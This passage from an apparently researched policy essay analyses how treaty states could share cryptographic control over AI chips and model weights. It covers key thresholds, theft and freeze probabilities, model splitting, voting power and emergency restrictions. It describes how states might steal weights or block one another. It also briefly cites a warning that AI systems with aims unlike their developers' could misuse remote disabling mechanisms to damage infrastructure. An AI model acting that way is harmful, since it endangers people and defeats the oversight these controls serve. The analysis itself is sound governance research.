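Ansari thinks a government laboratory could defeat the protections on individual chips but not on thousands of them. He therefore recommends hardware on which tampering leaves evidence for inspectors. That standard is sensible for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but it isn't enough to protect model weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need to break into only one device to extract a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that stopping well-equipped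 states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. But under a treaty, a government that helps guard a model might also want to steal it.

Some researchers would divide the model itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that parties who don't want to depend entirely on cryptography could each keep a physically separate part of a system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes this as model splitting, in which each party holds some of the model weights. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a version in which one monitored data center would do a small but crucial part of every computation, such as running one layer of the model. A government that seized another site would get an incomplete model, but if only one layer were missing,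 it might be able to train a replacement. The sites would also have to exchange data constantly.

Treaty signers are few and publicly known, so nobody can pose as many of them, and the others can sanction a state that cheats. But outsiders carried out most of the wallet thefts, whereas a state might attack an agreement it belongs to. It would already have its own key and know everyone's procedures in detail.

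Blockchain groups also had many chances to learn, because their failures were frequent, cost mostly money and left records for others to study. The first failure of a treaty key could release a dangerous model permanently. States could learn from trials instead. Sastry and colleagues recommend pilot studies and cite the Joint Verification Experiment, which showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests. Aarne and Petrie propose letting security researchers attack randomly chosen devices. Such trials can find technical flaws but can't show whether a government would sign, refuse or cheat in a crisis.

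*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on government inspections and enforcement instead of shared keys. Officials would have to approve and monitor training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and larger runs would be illegal. The US and China would initially govern the agreement, because it can adapt faster if fewer parties have to agree. This plan avoids the risk that a lost key stops everyone's chips, but a state could break the rules without first bypassing a lock on its chips.

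### Five members and two thresholds

Suppose the five members from the earlier example are states that share control over a model and its chips. A has a voting weight of 3, B and C have 2 each, and D and E have 1 each. A therefore has a veto if the threshold is 7, but no state has one if it is 6. The table assumes, as before, that each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being unavailable.

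| | Threshold 6 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of three keys that are enough, out of ten | 5 | 1 (A, B and C) |
| Chance of theft | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Chance of a freeze | 1 in 84 | 1 in 16 |

Three stolen keys can be enough at either threshold, so raising it from 6 to 7 helps only if the thief's three keys don't meet the higher threshold. If A is the thief, it needs only two more keys, such as those of B and D at threshold 6 or those of B and C at threshold 7.

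The higher threshold makes theft about four times less likely but a freeze about five times more likely, mainly because every action then needs A. *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, on Schneier's website, lists four possible states of a key, taken from a paper by Ittay Eyal: only the owner has it, nobody has it, both the owner and an attacker have it, or only the attacker has it. If only the attacker has A's key, the group can't act at threshold 7 without the attacker's help.

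A chip also can't distinguish a lost key from a refusal to sign. A might try to block the others without taking the blame by claiming to have lost its key. The treaty could let the other four replace A's key if they all agreed and 60 days passed without a cancellation signed with the old key. A could then stop an unjustified replacement, but only by showing that it still had the key. An attacker with the only copy could also cancel the replacement, so A's government would need a way to confirm the loss in person.

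A common way to measure voting power is to count the situations in which a member could change the result by switching its vote:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voting weight | 33% | 22% | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| Share of power at threshold 6 | 36% | 20% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Share of power at threshold 7 | 33% | 22% | 22% | 11% | 11% |

The study of the International Monetary Fund looks for thresholds at which members' power matches their voting weight. Using this measure, the five states would choose a threshold of 7, where the match is exact. That threshold would also give A a veto, but the measure doesn't show this because it treats the ability to block an action the same as the ability to pass one. Negotiators should therefore check separately which states can block an action alone.

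At threshold 6, the states can also protect themselves against the failure of any one supplier. State A could use one company's hardware, B and D another's, and C and E a third's, so that each company's hardware would hold keys with a combined voting weight of 3. A thief who broke one company's product would have only half the weight needed to act, and if one product stopped working, the other members could still act. At threshold 7, no choice of suppliers gives this protection, because the group can't act without A.

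### Different rules for different actions

One threshold for everything suits treaty keys badly, because some mistakes are permanent and others last only until the next vote. The same five states could use rules like these:

| Action | Voting weight needed | Wait | Chance that a thief could do it | Chance that missing keys would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release model weights | 8 | 60 days | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 7 |
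| Renew chips' permission to run | 5 | None | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 |
| Restrict chips in an emergency | 4 | None | 1 in 84 | 1 in 1,700 |

**Releasing model weights.** A release needs A, B, C and either D or E. The high threshold makes sense because the members can approve a delayed release later but can't undo a mistaken one. During the 60-day wait, any two members could cancel the release. The members should also encrypt each version of a model with a new key, as the surveillance system does for each video, so that approval for one version doesn't unlock the next.

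But A, B and C could each demand concessions in exchange for their signatures. The state that trained the model might also have kept an unencrypted copy, in which case it would benefit from every delay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) notes that participating states may want the model weights themselves, partly because running a model in several places can be faster and more efficient.

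Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that could meet part of this demand, which is to encrypt the model weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. If the hardware were secure, adding chips to that group would be less dangerous than a full release, and a voting weight of 6 might be enough to approve it. But a state that broke into one of those chips would have the model permanently, so the group should stay small until the hardware has withstood serious attacks.

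**Renewing permission to run.** Permission could last three months, and members could renew it from six weeks before it expires, giving them time to replace a lost key. At a threshold of 5, no single state could shut down everyone's chips. A thief with enough keys could only keep running chips that the members had wanted to stop, and only if those keys still worked at each renewal. In the introduction to its series on international AGI projects, Forethought argues that other countries should influence only a few decisions, because a project that consulted them daily would be less feasible and more bureaucratic. The same concern is a reason to keep renewals easy.

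The objection is that cautious members couldn't stop a danger the majority accepted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might have a veto over chips for AI research, while chips that serve users would fall back on permanent rules, so disputes wouldn't affect hospitals and businesses. But Ansari expects that training and ordinary use may become harder to tell apart, and states would then disagree about which group a chip belongs in.

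**Restricting chips in an emergency.** Members with a combined voting weight of 4 could stop new large training runs for 14 days. A could do this with any other member, and B and C could do it together, but no state could do it alone. An extension, or a second restriction within six months, would need a weight of 6. The low threshold is reasonable because the restriction ends automatically and a warning may leave little time for negotiation. The chips' firmware would limit this emergency power to a short list of restrictions, whereas Arbitrum's council can move any balance on the network.

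Anyone who stole two keys could misuse the restriction, and even a two-week halt could help an attacker or a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or AI systems that don't share their developers' aims, might use a remote disabling mechanism to damage computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or even endangering people. The restriction should therefore leave running systems alone, although it then couldn't stop a dangerous model already in use.

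Changing any of these rules should need 8 keys, the same as releasing a model. With keys as unreliable as those in the table, the members would be unable to approve a repair about one time in seven. They could use the emergency power while they replaced the missing keys, but 14 days might not be enough.
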